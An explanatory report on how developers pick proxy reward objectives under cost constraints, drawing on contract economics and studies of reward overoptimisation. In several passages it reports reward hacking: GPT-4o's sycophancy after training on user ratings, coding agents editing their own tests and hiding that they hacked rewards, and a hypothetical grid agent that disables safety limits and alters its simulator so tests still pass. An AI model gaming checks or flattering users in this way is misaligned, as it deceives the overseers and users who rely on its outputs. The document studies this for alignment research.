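# How principals choose proxy objectives for AI systems when training and hosting cost money

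## The decision and its parts

Developers train an AI system by giving it an objective, usually a numerical score, and adjusting the system until it scores well. The score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. Some proxies cost far more to build and run than others, so whoever pays for the system faces an economic choice as well as a technical one. Economists have studied a similar choice for decades in how firms pay employees and contractors.

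Suppose a software firm wants an assistant to handle its customers' requests. It could train the assistant on user ratings from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer, which cost almost nothing to collect. It could write rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "applies the correct refund policy", and have another language model grade every answer against them. Or it could build practice tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether the refund went through or whether the repaired code passes its tests. The firm wants customers to get what they came for and keep paying, and it cares about these scores only as a means to that end.

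In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little thought to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a follow-up post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it added that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. OpenAI withdrew the update. Because it had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings as an objective, but the company listed the ratings among the likely causes.

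### Training on a score

Ratings, rubrics and checked results can all be used to score responses in reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the model's responses are much closer to whatever the grader rewards.

People cannot read every response that training generates, so developers who want to train on human opinion usually build a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. They show raters pairs of responses, record which one each rater prefers, and fit the reward model's scores to those choices. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher than the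 other has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The reward model then grades the assistant's responses, so the assistant's score depends on a prediction of what people would think.

Checked results need no such prediction, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Developers therefore use them mostly in mathematics and coding. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, a developer with a reliable check must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. Rubrics can be used for tasks with no single right answer. A language model judges the response on each criterion and the developer combines the marks into one number, so the score depends on how well the model judges.

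A firm can also combine these options. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that Chen and colleagues got better results from using checked answers and rubrics together than from using either alone. It also describes how Yuan and colleagues used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that a right-or-wrong check misses. If a firm weights the parts of its objective, as OpenAI did, changing the weights changes the objective even if the parts stay the same.

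### The decision rule

An unsigned and undated series of blog posts, which opens with *An economic model for AI governance*, represents the choice of proxy objective with a few symbols. In this report, the principal is whoever pays for the AI system and chooses its objective. The series calls this party the "manager", but economists more often use "principal" for a person or organisation that delegates a task. The public is everyone who is affected by what the system delivers but has no say in choosing its objective.

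| Symbol | Read as | Meaning | For the software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | "x" | realised outcome: how much of what the principal wants the system in fact delivers | share of requests properly resolved |
| x̂ | "x-hat" | proxy objective: what the system has to optimise | ratings, rubric marks or checked results |
| ξ | "xi" | alignment distribution: how likely each outcome is, given the proxy | the odds of a good or a poor assistant |
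| ρ | "rho" | benefit: what the outcome is worth to the principal | revenue from customers who stay |
| c | "c" | cost of training and hosting the system with that proxy | graders, practice tasks, computing power |
| u | "u" | public utility: what the outcome is worth to the public | time and money the customers save |

The principal's problem is to

choose x̂ to maximise E[ρ(x) | x̂] − c(x̂), where x ~ ξ(x̂).

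The E stands for expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability. The vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that x follows the distribution on its right. Of all the objectives the principal could set, the principal chooses the one with the highest average value of what the system would deliver, minus the cost. The benefit may come from the principal's own use of the system or from payments by the public.

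Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose each percentage point of resolved requests is worth $100,000 to the firm.

| Proxy objective | Requests resolved | Expected benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | 80% or 40%, equally likely | $6.0m | $1.0m | $5.0m |
| Graded rubrics | 80% or 60%, equally likely | $7.0m | $2.5m | $4.5m |
| Checked results | 75% for certain | $7.5m | $3.5m | $4.0m |

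The firm trains on ratings because the saving outweighs the loss in quality, even though ratings give the worst assistant on average. Suppose that a resolution rate below 50 per cent would also drive away a client worth $2 million. Ratings have an even chance of producing such a rate, so their expected benefit falls by $1 million and their net value falls to $4 million, and rubrics become the better choice. The average outcome under each proxy is the same as before, but a bad outcome now costs the firm more, so the model needs a whole distribution ξ rather than a single forecast.

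The principal picks x̂, not x. According to the series, the model would be a fairly standard control problem if the principal could pick x directly. The randomness in x represents the principal's uncertainty, because a firm may not fully understand its system or may be unable to express exactly what it wants as an objective.

Under perfect alignment, the principal gets exactly what the objective specifies. The series writes this as ξ(x̂) = x, but it uses the same equation whenever the objective determines the outcome with certainty, even if that outcome is bad. Its second part, *Modeling some failure modes of AI*, uses the clearer form x = x̂. The decision rule then simplifies to choosing x to maximise ρ(x) − c(x), the textbook problem of a firm deciding how much to produce. The equation x = x̂ only makes sense if the objective and outcome share a scale, so that a principal can ask for a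 70 per cent resolution rate and get one. Thumbs-up counts and rubric marks are not on the outcome's scale, so perfect alignment is best treated as a reference point for measuring real choices.

### Two gaps

Things can go wrong between the principal and the system when x̂ differs from x. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe an early example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. Instead, the system scored highly by circling around a cluster of targets and never finished the course.

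Things can also go wrong between the public and the principal when ρ and u differ, even if the system does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose each percentage point of resolved requests is worth $200,000 to the software firm's customers, before subtracting what they pay. In the first version of the example, the firm gains $1 million by training on ratings instead of checked results, but its customers lose $3 million because the assistant resolves on average 60 per cent of requests instead of 75.

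The blog series gives an example with both gaps. A firm automates part of its production, and x is the amount of automation. Workers gain from automation up to a point x*, because it raises productivity, and lose beyond it, because it displaces them. The firm's net cost is lowest at a different point, x†. If the firm decides, it picks x†, and the distance between x† and x* is the gap between public and principal. If the firm then instructs its AI system to automate as much as possible, and the system overshoots by some amount δ, the result is x = x̂ + δ, where x̂ is the level the firm aims for. A firm unaware of δ ends up with more automation than it wanted. A firm that knows δ exists but doesn't know its size can aim lower and do better, though still worse than if it knew the size.

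The overshoot hurts the workers further if x† is already above x*, but if x† is below x*, a modest overshoot moves the outcome towards what they prefer. Closing the gap between a principal and its system is therefore not always good for the public. *Modeling some failure modes of AI* has the condition on x† the other way round, which conflicts with its own assumption that workers gain up to x*.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, divides the value alignment problem into three axes, which are objectives, information and principals. Objectives and principals correspond roughly to the two gaps. Information is a separate axis because a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail its owner if nobody can monitor or verify what it produces. The blog model includes the principal's ignorance in the spread of ξ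 rather than treating it separately.

It also assumes that the public and the principal hold the same beliefs about ξ, which its author concedes is false in some important cases. A firm that has tested its assistant for months knows more than its customers about how the objective turns into behaviour. According to Futurism, OpenAI went ahead with the ChatGPT update despite reports from expert testers about the model's behaviour. Its users did not have those reports.

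The assumption matters most when the public, or a government on its behalf, tries to pay for better outcomes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies contracts between parties with different models of the world, and finds that a party who offers a contract and ignores the difference may get a poor deal or a refusal. Its remedy is for that party to list the models the other side might hold, update their probabilities over repeated dealings, and compute the cheapest workable payment from the current best estimate. A public body dealing with an AI developer would be the party making the offer, and it would need repeated dealings to learn from.

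The later parts of the series add competing principals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same formulas for safety and performance to study developers who race one another.

### Contracts with gaps in them

The model builds on what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose interests or information differ. In theory, a complete contract would solve the problem by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write one. The computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Hadfield applied this work to AI by treating the reward function, the rule that scores a system, as the counterpart of the contract.

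Reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons contracts do. People drafting a contract cannot think of every contingency, and neither can people designing a reward. Some contract terms cannot be enforced because no court could verify them, and some rewards cannot be implemented because nobody knows how to train a system on them. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may decide that a remote possibility is not worth the lawyer's time, or leave a matter open and renegotiate once they know more. A developer may similarly save on engineering, or release a system now and revise its reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that the task is to design the best incomplete reward. The decision rule includes the cost term c because a better proxy may cost more than it is worth, in which case choosing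 a flawed one is not a mistake.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives on a measurable task draw effort away from unmeasurable ones. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there.

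*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 paper mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair because that paper offers analogies and a research agenda but no optimisation problem to solve. The blog series supplies a simple one.

### How an AI system differs from a hired worker

The principal of an AI system sets the system's objective, whereas an employer has to work around an employee's existing preferences with pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. LaCroix concludes that there is no inherent conflict of values between a person and a machine, only the conflict that comes from being unable to specify an objective completely and correctly. The system also receives no wage, so the decision rule has no term for its pay and no condition that it must find the job worth taking. The term c covers only what the principal spends on training and hosting.

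An employee also follows norms that a reward function leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation fill the gaps in the contract. Language models pick up much of this common sense from human writing, so the problem is smaller for a present-day assistant than for the robot. But training on a score can weaken these habits, as the flattering version of ChatGPT suggests.

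Some economists model AI agents as though they worked for pay. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an agent maximises the user's payment minus its own cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this rests partly on conflating agents with the companies that provide them. The assumption is reasonable when a customer buys an agent's services by the task, because the provider cares about the fee and the computing bill. It fits less well when the principal trains and hosts the system itself. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from a task that nobody authorised. In one version of that model, owners can improve their control by paying for verification, an expense that would fall under c in the blog series.

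## From the proxy objective to the realised outcome

The alignment distribution ξ describes what a principal can expect from a given proxy. A proxy can rank most answers correctly and still lead to poor outcomes, because training pushes the system towards the highest-scoring answers, which include those the proxy overrates. So ξ depends on which answers the proxy misranks, how often it does so, and how far training goes.

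### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a principal who cares about L attributes of the world but can put only J < L of them into the objective. The principal's utility U, which corresponds to the benefit ρ and not to the public utility u, rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The system changes the world gradually until its score is as high as the resources allow.

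If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Suppose an assistant divides 10 units of effort between speed (a) and accuracy (b). The principal's utility is U = ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last, but the proxy rewards only speed.

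| Speed (a) | Accuracy (b) | Proxy score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

Moving from the third row to the fourth raises the score by less than 1 per cent and lowers U by 2.3, and U keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero. But if the assistant starts at (1, 1) with eight units of effort idle, U first rises from 0 to 2.20 as the idle effort goes into speed, so a principal who judged the proxy by its early results would be pleased with it. U falls only once speed begins to take effort away from accuracy.

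Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions that together make the loss unlimited. First, for any level of utility, the set of states that the resources permit and that give the principal at least that much must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes U below any given level. The example above meets the first condition, and its loss is unlimited because accuracy can fall almost to zero. With a floor of b = 1, U would fall no lower than 2.20.

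Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough for compactness if the value of spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. Whichever two of these attributes the proxy includes, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

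Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is too weak a condition because, without low floors, a principal may end up better off. In Neth's example, the principal values x + y, neither can be negative, resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, and the proxy counts only x. Compactness holds, yet a system that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends near (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever utility has a lower limit, and incomplete proxies do damage in those cases too. This second objection matters for commercial principals. A company can't usually lose more than it owns, so its benefit has a lower limit, but a bad proxy can still ruin it.

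Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then never reaches a best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

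In the speed and accuracy example, where neither can fall below 1, Minimal Balance holds because the best state is (5, 5). If the assistant also starts there, Actual Balance holds and optimising the crude proxy lowers U from 3.22 to 2.20. If it starts at (2, 2), Actual Balance fails and the principal gains, because U rises from 1.39 to 2.20. Many firms are probably in the second position when they first automate a task, since they are comparing an imperfect assistant with no assistant. Neth calls the difference in U between the best state and the proxy's end point the ideal proxy loss, which here is 3.22 − 2.20 = 1.02. If cost is measured in the same units as U, optimising the true objective is worthwhile when the extra cost is no more than 1.02.

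Both analyses describe the long run and give no rate, so a principal can't use them to predict how bad the outcome will be at release. Both also assume a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal can keep gaining by regularly rewriting the proxy around the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the system wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and a principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A principal could instead stop optimising when the outcome gets worse, which only requires knowing the direction of change, but even that can be hard to know if the damage is slow to appear.

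### Scored and unscored effort

The system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives no weight to what the proxy omits, but real assistants usually keep some good behaviour that the current score doesn't reward. The economics of multi-task work, including Holmström and Milgrom's result about measurable and unmeasurable tasks, can describe this mix of rewarded and unrewarded behaviour. Baker showed in 1992 that if a performance measure correlates imperfectly with what the employer wants, paying for it systematically distorts effort.

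In Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which builds on both results, an answer has several qualities, and the AI system divides a limited budget of effort among them, with diminishing returns on each. The principal values quality i at weight w_i. The evaluation scores some of the qualities, giving quality i weight r_i, and ignores the rest. The system then behaves as though its own weights were

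λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a scored quality, and

(1 − λ)w_i for an unscored one.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far behaviour follows the score instead of the principal's aims. The distortion index, D_i, is the system's weight on quality i divided by the principal's weight on it.

In a simple example, the principal values two qualities equally, with w = 1 for both. The system divides one unit of effort between them, and the return on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation scores only the first quality, with weight 1. At λ = 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the system splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2, while the principal would want 0.5 to 0.5. The value delivered is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, about 5 per cent below the maximum of 1.41.

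| λ | Effort on scored and unscored quality | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.41 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 1.40 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 29% |

The loss grows much faster than λ, so a crude score does little harm when the system mostly retains its developer's aims, but serious harm when the system follows the score closely.

Wang and Huang propose the index as a forecast that developers can compute before release by reading a reward model's weights from its gradients. Their leading example is sycophancy. If raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing falsehood, the reward model gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the system overinvests in pleasing people. The index needs care in use because effort depends on how the indices compare with one another, whereas Wang and Huang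 treat 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little. If the score's weight in the example drops to 0.8, the first quality has an index of 0.9 and the other only 0.5. The first quality then receives 76 per cent of the effort, although by Wang and Huang's rule the system should neglect it.

They also argue that the problem gets worse as developers give systems more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, whether the system used it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a constant share of pairs needs its own test, the cost of complete evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, while the cost of adding tools grows only in proportion to their number. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square therefore covers a shrinking share of the qualities that matter.

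The constant share is the weakest assumption. A tool that issues refunds and a tool that books meetings may never affect each other, and if each new tool interacts with only a few others, the cost of evaluation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools. The share also counts every quality equally, so a developer who tests the most valuable combinations first may leave little of value unchecked. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores, but they report no results from such an experiment.

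A single overall grade for the whole task could avoid the need to test combinations separately if it weights the qualities as the principal does. In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's objective is a weighted sum of the qualities. If the grade equals that sum, the system divides its effort exactly as the principal would, whatever λ is. In the example, scoring q₁ + q₂ restores the 0.5 to 0.5 split. Wang and Huang reject a single grade because compressing all the qualities into one number loses the most information, but the distortion comes from wrong or missing weights. In practice, a grader who looks at a long task as a whole may not notice some of its qualities, which amounts to giving them no weight.

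Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to avoid weights by replacing the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and a threshold for acceptable performance. Once the system meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no further credit, so it can't make up for failing another. In their example, a driving system is trained to imitate people. Slightly better predictions on wide, empty roads can outweigh a 50% chance of hitting a rare obstacle, because such obstacles contribute so little to the average. With thresholds, the system fails the obstacle requirement no matter how well it handles empty roads.

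This approach also lets a principal estimate part of ξ before release by testing the system on requirements it never trained on, but this takes a lot of data. The simpler of the two methods needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 test examples to measure the gap between training requirements and the wider population to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement included in the population.

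A principal can reduce distortion by scoring more qualities or by lowering λ, which means training the system to hold the principal's aims more firmly. Wang and Huang assert that the two are complements, each making the other more valuable, and that developers should therefore pursue them together. They offer no proof, and the condition they state implies the opposite. If the loss has a positive cross-derivative in λ and the share of qualities left unscored, as they say, then lowering λ helps less when the evaluation covers more qualities.

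In the example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0 recovers the whole 5 per cent loss if the evaluation scores only the first quality. It recovers nothing if the evaluation scores both qualities with the right weights, because there is then no loss. Better evaluation and better internalised aims are substitutes here, so a principal with a limited budget can reasonably spend it on whichever is cheaper.

### Measured overoptimisation

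These models predict that a proxy can stop being useful under optimisation pressure, but not when. Overoptimisation means training on a proxy past the point where the realised outcome starts to get worse, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies. Because they could consult the gold model at any point, they could track the true score as the proxy score rose.

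They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. To compare amounts of optimisation they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system's choice of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

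R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β measures how quickly that usefulness declines as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score there. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that makes the selected answer worse on average, though its proxy score is higher. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually.

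Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so a principal who wants a better proxy has to pay for new judgements. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise any sooner. Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, penalising the system for moving away from the original model. In their set-up, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

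Random error in the proxy can't fully explain these curves. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both following a normal distribution, then the expected true gain would be a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

variance of the true score ÷ (variance of the true score + variance of the noise).

With equal variances, half of every improvement in the proxy score would be real. The principal would gain less than expected, but more optimisation would always help. Because the gold score actually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other shape or there is a different kind of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one possible error, in which raising the proxy score worsens something the proxy doesn't measure.

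Direct alignment algorithms adjust the language model from the comparisons themselves, which saves the cost of a separate reward model but doesn't remove the problem of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms well, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Longer answers are a well-known way for systems to raise their scores, but correcting for length did not cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

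Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They show that in their model the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning starts from a familiar fact about the normal distribution, which is that the best of m random draws lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help the system find anything much better than the best of the relevant ones among those. The divergence limit caps the gain separately, much as if the system could choose from only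 about e^K answers.

A later test of the rule used newer models than Gao and colleagues had. A reward model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The rule explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in true reward, and it still fitted the results when noise was added to the judgements.

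Because the ceiling grows with the square root of a logarithm, a principal must pay for many more comparisons to raise it substantially. Ignoring p, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12 per cent, and raising it by 41 per cent takes 100 million. The rule also ties the amount of training to the amount of data, since a divergence limit well above ln(pM) adds risk without raising the attainable gain. In this theory, the true reward levels off if the proxy is suitably built, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall.

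The content of the feedback matters too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares a proxy that learned from a stronger expert model's numerical scores and written comments with one that learned from the scores alone. The system overoptimised the scores-only proxy within 200 training steps in every round. Updating that proxy with new expert scores corrected it each time, but the system soon overoptimised the new version too. In the study, proxies that agreed better with the expert generally lasted longer before the system overoptimised them, so checking agreement gives a developer a cheap test before paying for a full run.

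Overoptimising a learned score is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the principal wanted. Systems also hack rewards based on checked results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite work by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on coding agents that modify the tests meant to check their code. Neth cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues on models that hack rewards in coding and problem-solving and obscure the fact. These cases show that current models game checks as well as opinions, but they don't provide a rate that a principal could put into ξ.

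The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the effect of a check also depends on how training uses it. Rewarding correct answers concentrates the system on a narrow set of responses, while penalising wrong ones spreads probability over the alternatives and leaves more room for exploration.

Mathematics is the main exception. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the score and the goal are the same. In the notation of the decision rule, x = x̂. Software tests come close, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

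Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even the objective its developer wrote down, because the model is finite, the data are a sample and the training algorithm stops short of the optimum. These errors add to any flaw in the proxy. They also argue that developers can never locate the breaking point in advance, which is too strong as a general rule. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They could do this because they had a gold score to fit the curve to. A principal without one would have to buy trustworthy judgements of the outcome during training, and would then have to weigh benefit against cost when deciding how much training to pay for.

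### Small errors and very bad outcomes

In the experiments, overoptimised systems gave worse answers. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines theoretically whether a nearly correct proxy could lead to something far worse. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit, by any method, drives the value people care about to its lowest possible level.

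A simple example is a railway junction where a system controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one or the other is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that matches these values in three of the four positions but gives the crash a value of 1 is catastrophic, because the system would choose the crash. More generally, in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a single wrong value can make a proxy catastrophic. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 combined positions, and a proxy could give the correct value to all but one of them and still lead the system to the worst position.

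Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy also exists in a continuous world, however small the permitted error and however rarely the proxy may exceed it. The main step in their proof is to add a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state, high enough to make that state look best. The spike covers so little of the world that random testing almost never finds it, but unlimited optimisation eventually does.

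Including every attribute in the proxy isn't a complete defence either, because the proxy may trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant system that correctly tracks both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy can rise with both and still lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Similarly, the proxy 99 ln a + ln b rewards both speed and accuracy, but its best point is (9.9, 0.1), where the principal's utility is −0.01.

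Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer must tell a system to make its objective safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and pursues an objective that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the value of random behaviour and the much lower value of optimising an arbitrary goal. Random behaviour is mostly harmless in their account, because doing serious damage takes skill. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. A very capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

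The theorem sets a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain. This limit is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. It grows as that chance falls, because a designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be possible has to describe many acceptable ones.

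The answer depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and any particular outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the limit is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used, but a large developer could collect that many. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive totals by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

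The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. But trained models routinely generalise, and a reward model that has learned to mark down one false answer will usually mark down others like it. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous, assuming that a group is no easier to bring about than any one of its members. They leave open whether their result applies to systems that developers stop training early and release with fixed parameters, which is how most language models reach their users. They also prove that when capability is suitably limited, even a proxy containing little information can lead to better results than random behaviour.

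Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. This expectation has some support, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and a function that is right everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state is not simple. Cross and colleagues caution that this argument isn't yet a proof, because what counts as simple depends on the training process.

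Limited optimisation also makes a rare error less dangerous. With twenty switches and one position wrongly given the highest score, a system that searches every position will certainly choose the crash, whereas a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random positions has about a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering it.

The errors that developers find in reward models, such as a bias toward long or flattering answers, are broad and easy for training to exploit, but they are milder. If a proxy gives speed twice its proper weight, as in 2 ln a + ln b, the assistant splits its effort 6.67 to 3.33 and the principal's utility falls only from 3.22 to 3.10.

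## What it costs to train a system on a given objective

A principal who wants a proxy with fewer exploitable errors usually has to pay for it. The training part of the cost c can be written as

training cost = W + pN + B + C.

W is the cost of writing down what the principal wants. N is the number of judgements the principal collects, and p is the price of each. B is the cost of building graders and practice environments, and C is the cost of the computing power used in optimisation. The size of each cost depends on the objective. Thumbs-up ratings need almost no writing or building. A practice task that a program can check may cost thousands of dollars to build, but it needs no human judgements after that.

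### Writing down what is wanted

Economists have studied W in contracts. *Costly Contract Contingencies* (Dye, 1985) models a market in which contingent contracts cost money to write. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) gives an airport example. The principal wants a guard to check a passenger's passport if and only if the passenger has a moustache, and to search the bag if and only if it is red. Describing each event and each action takes a sentence, and the cost of the contract grows with the number of sentences. The principal gains π_k each time the guard correctly matches action k to event k.

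A clause is worth writing if its total gain over all the times it applies exceeds the cost of writing it. Suppose the software firm handles a million requests a year, a mishandled request costs it $50, and each new clause in its rubric costs $2,000 to draft and test. A clause for a situation that arises once in 10,000 requests prevents up to 100 mistakes and saves up to $5,000, so the firm writes it. One for a situation that arises once in 100,000 requests saves up to $500, so the firm leaves it out. The break-even point is one request in 25,000. If a language model can draft and test clauses for $100 each, the break-even point moves to one in 500,000.

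An essay from AEI, a US think tank, suggests that language models could make clauses cheap to draft. The thinking behind the clauses is harder to save on. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, counts the effort of imagining contingencies and working out their implications as a separate cost. A model can draft many clauses quickly, but someone at the firm still has to decide whether each one reflects what the firm wants.

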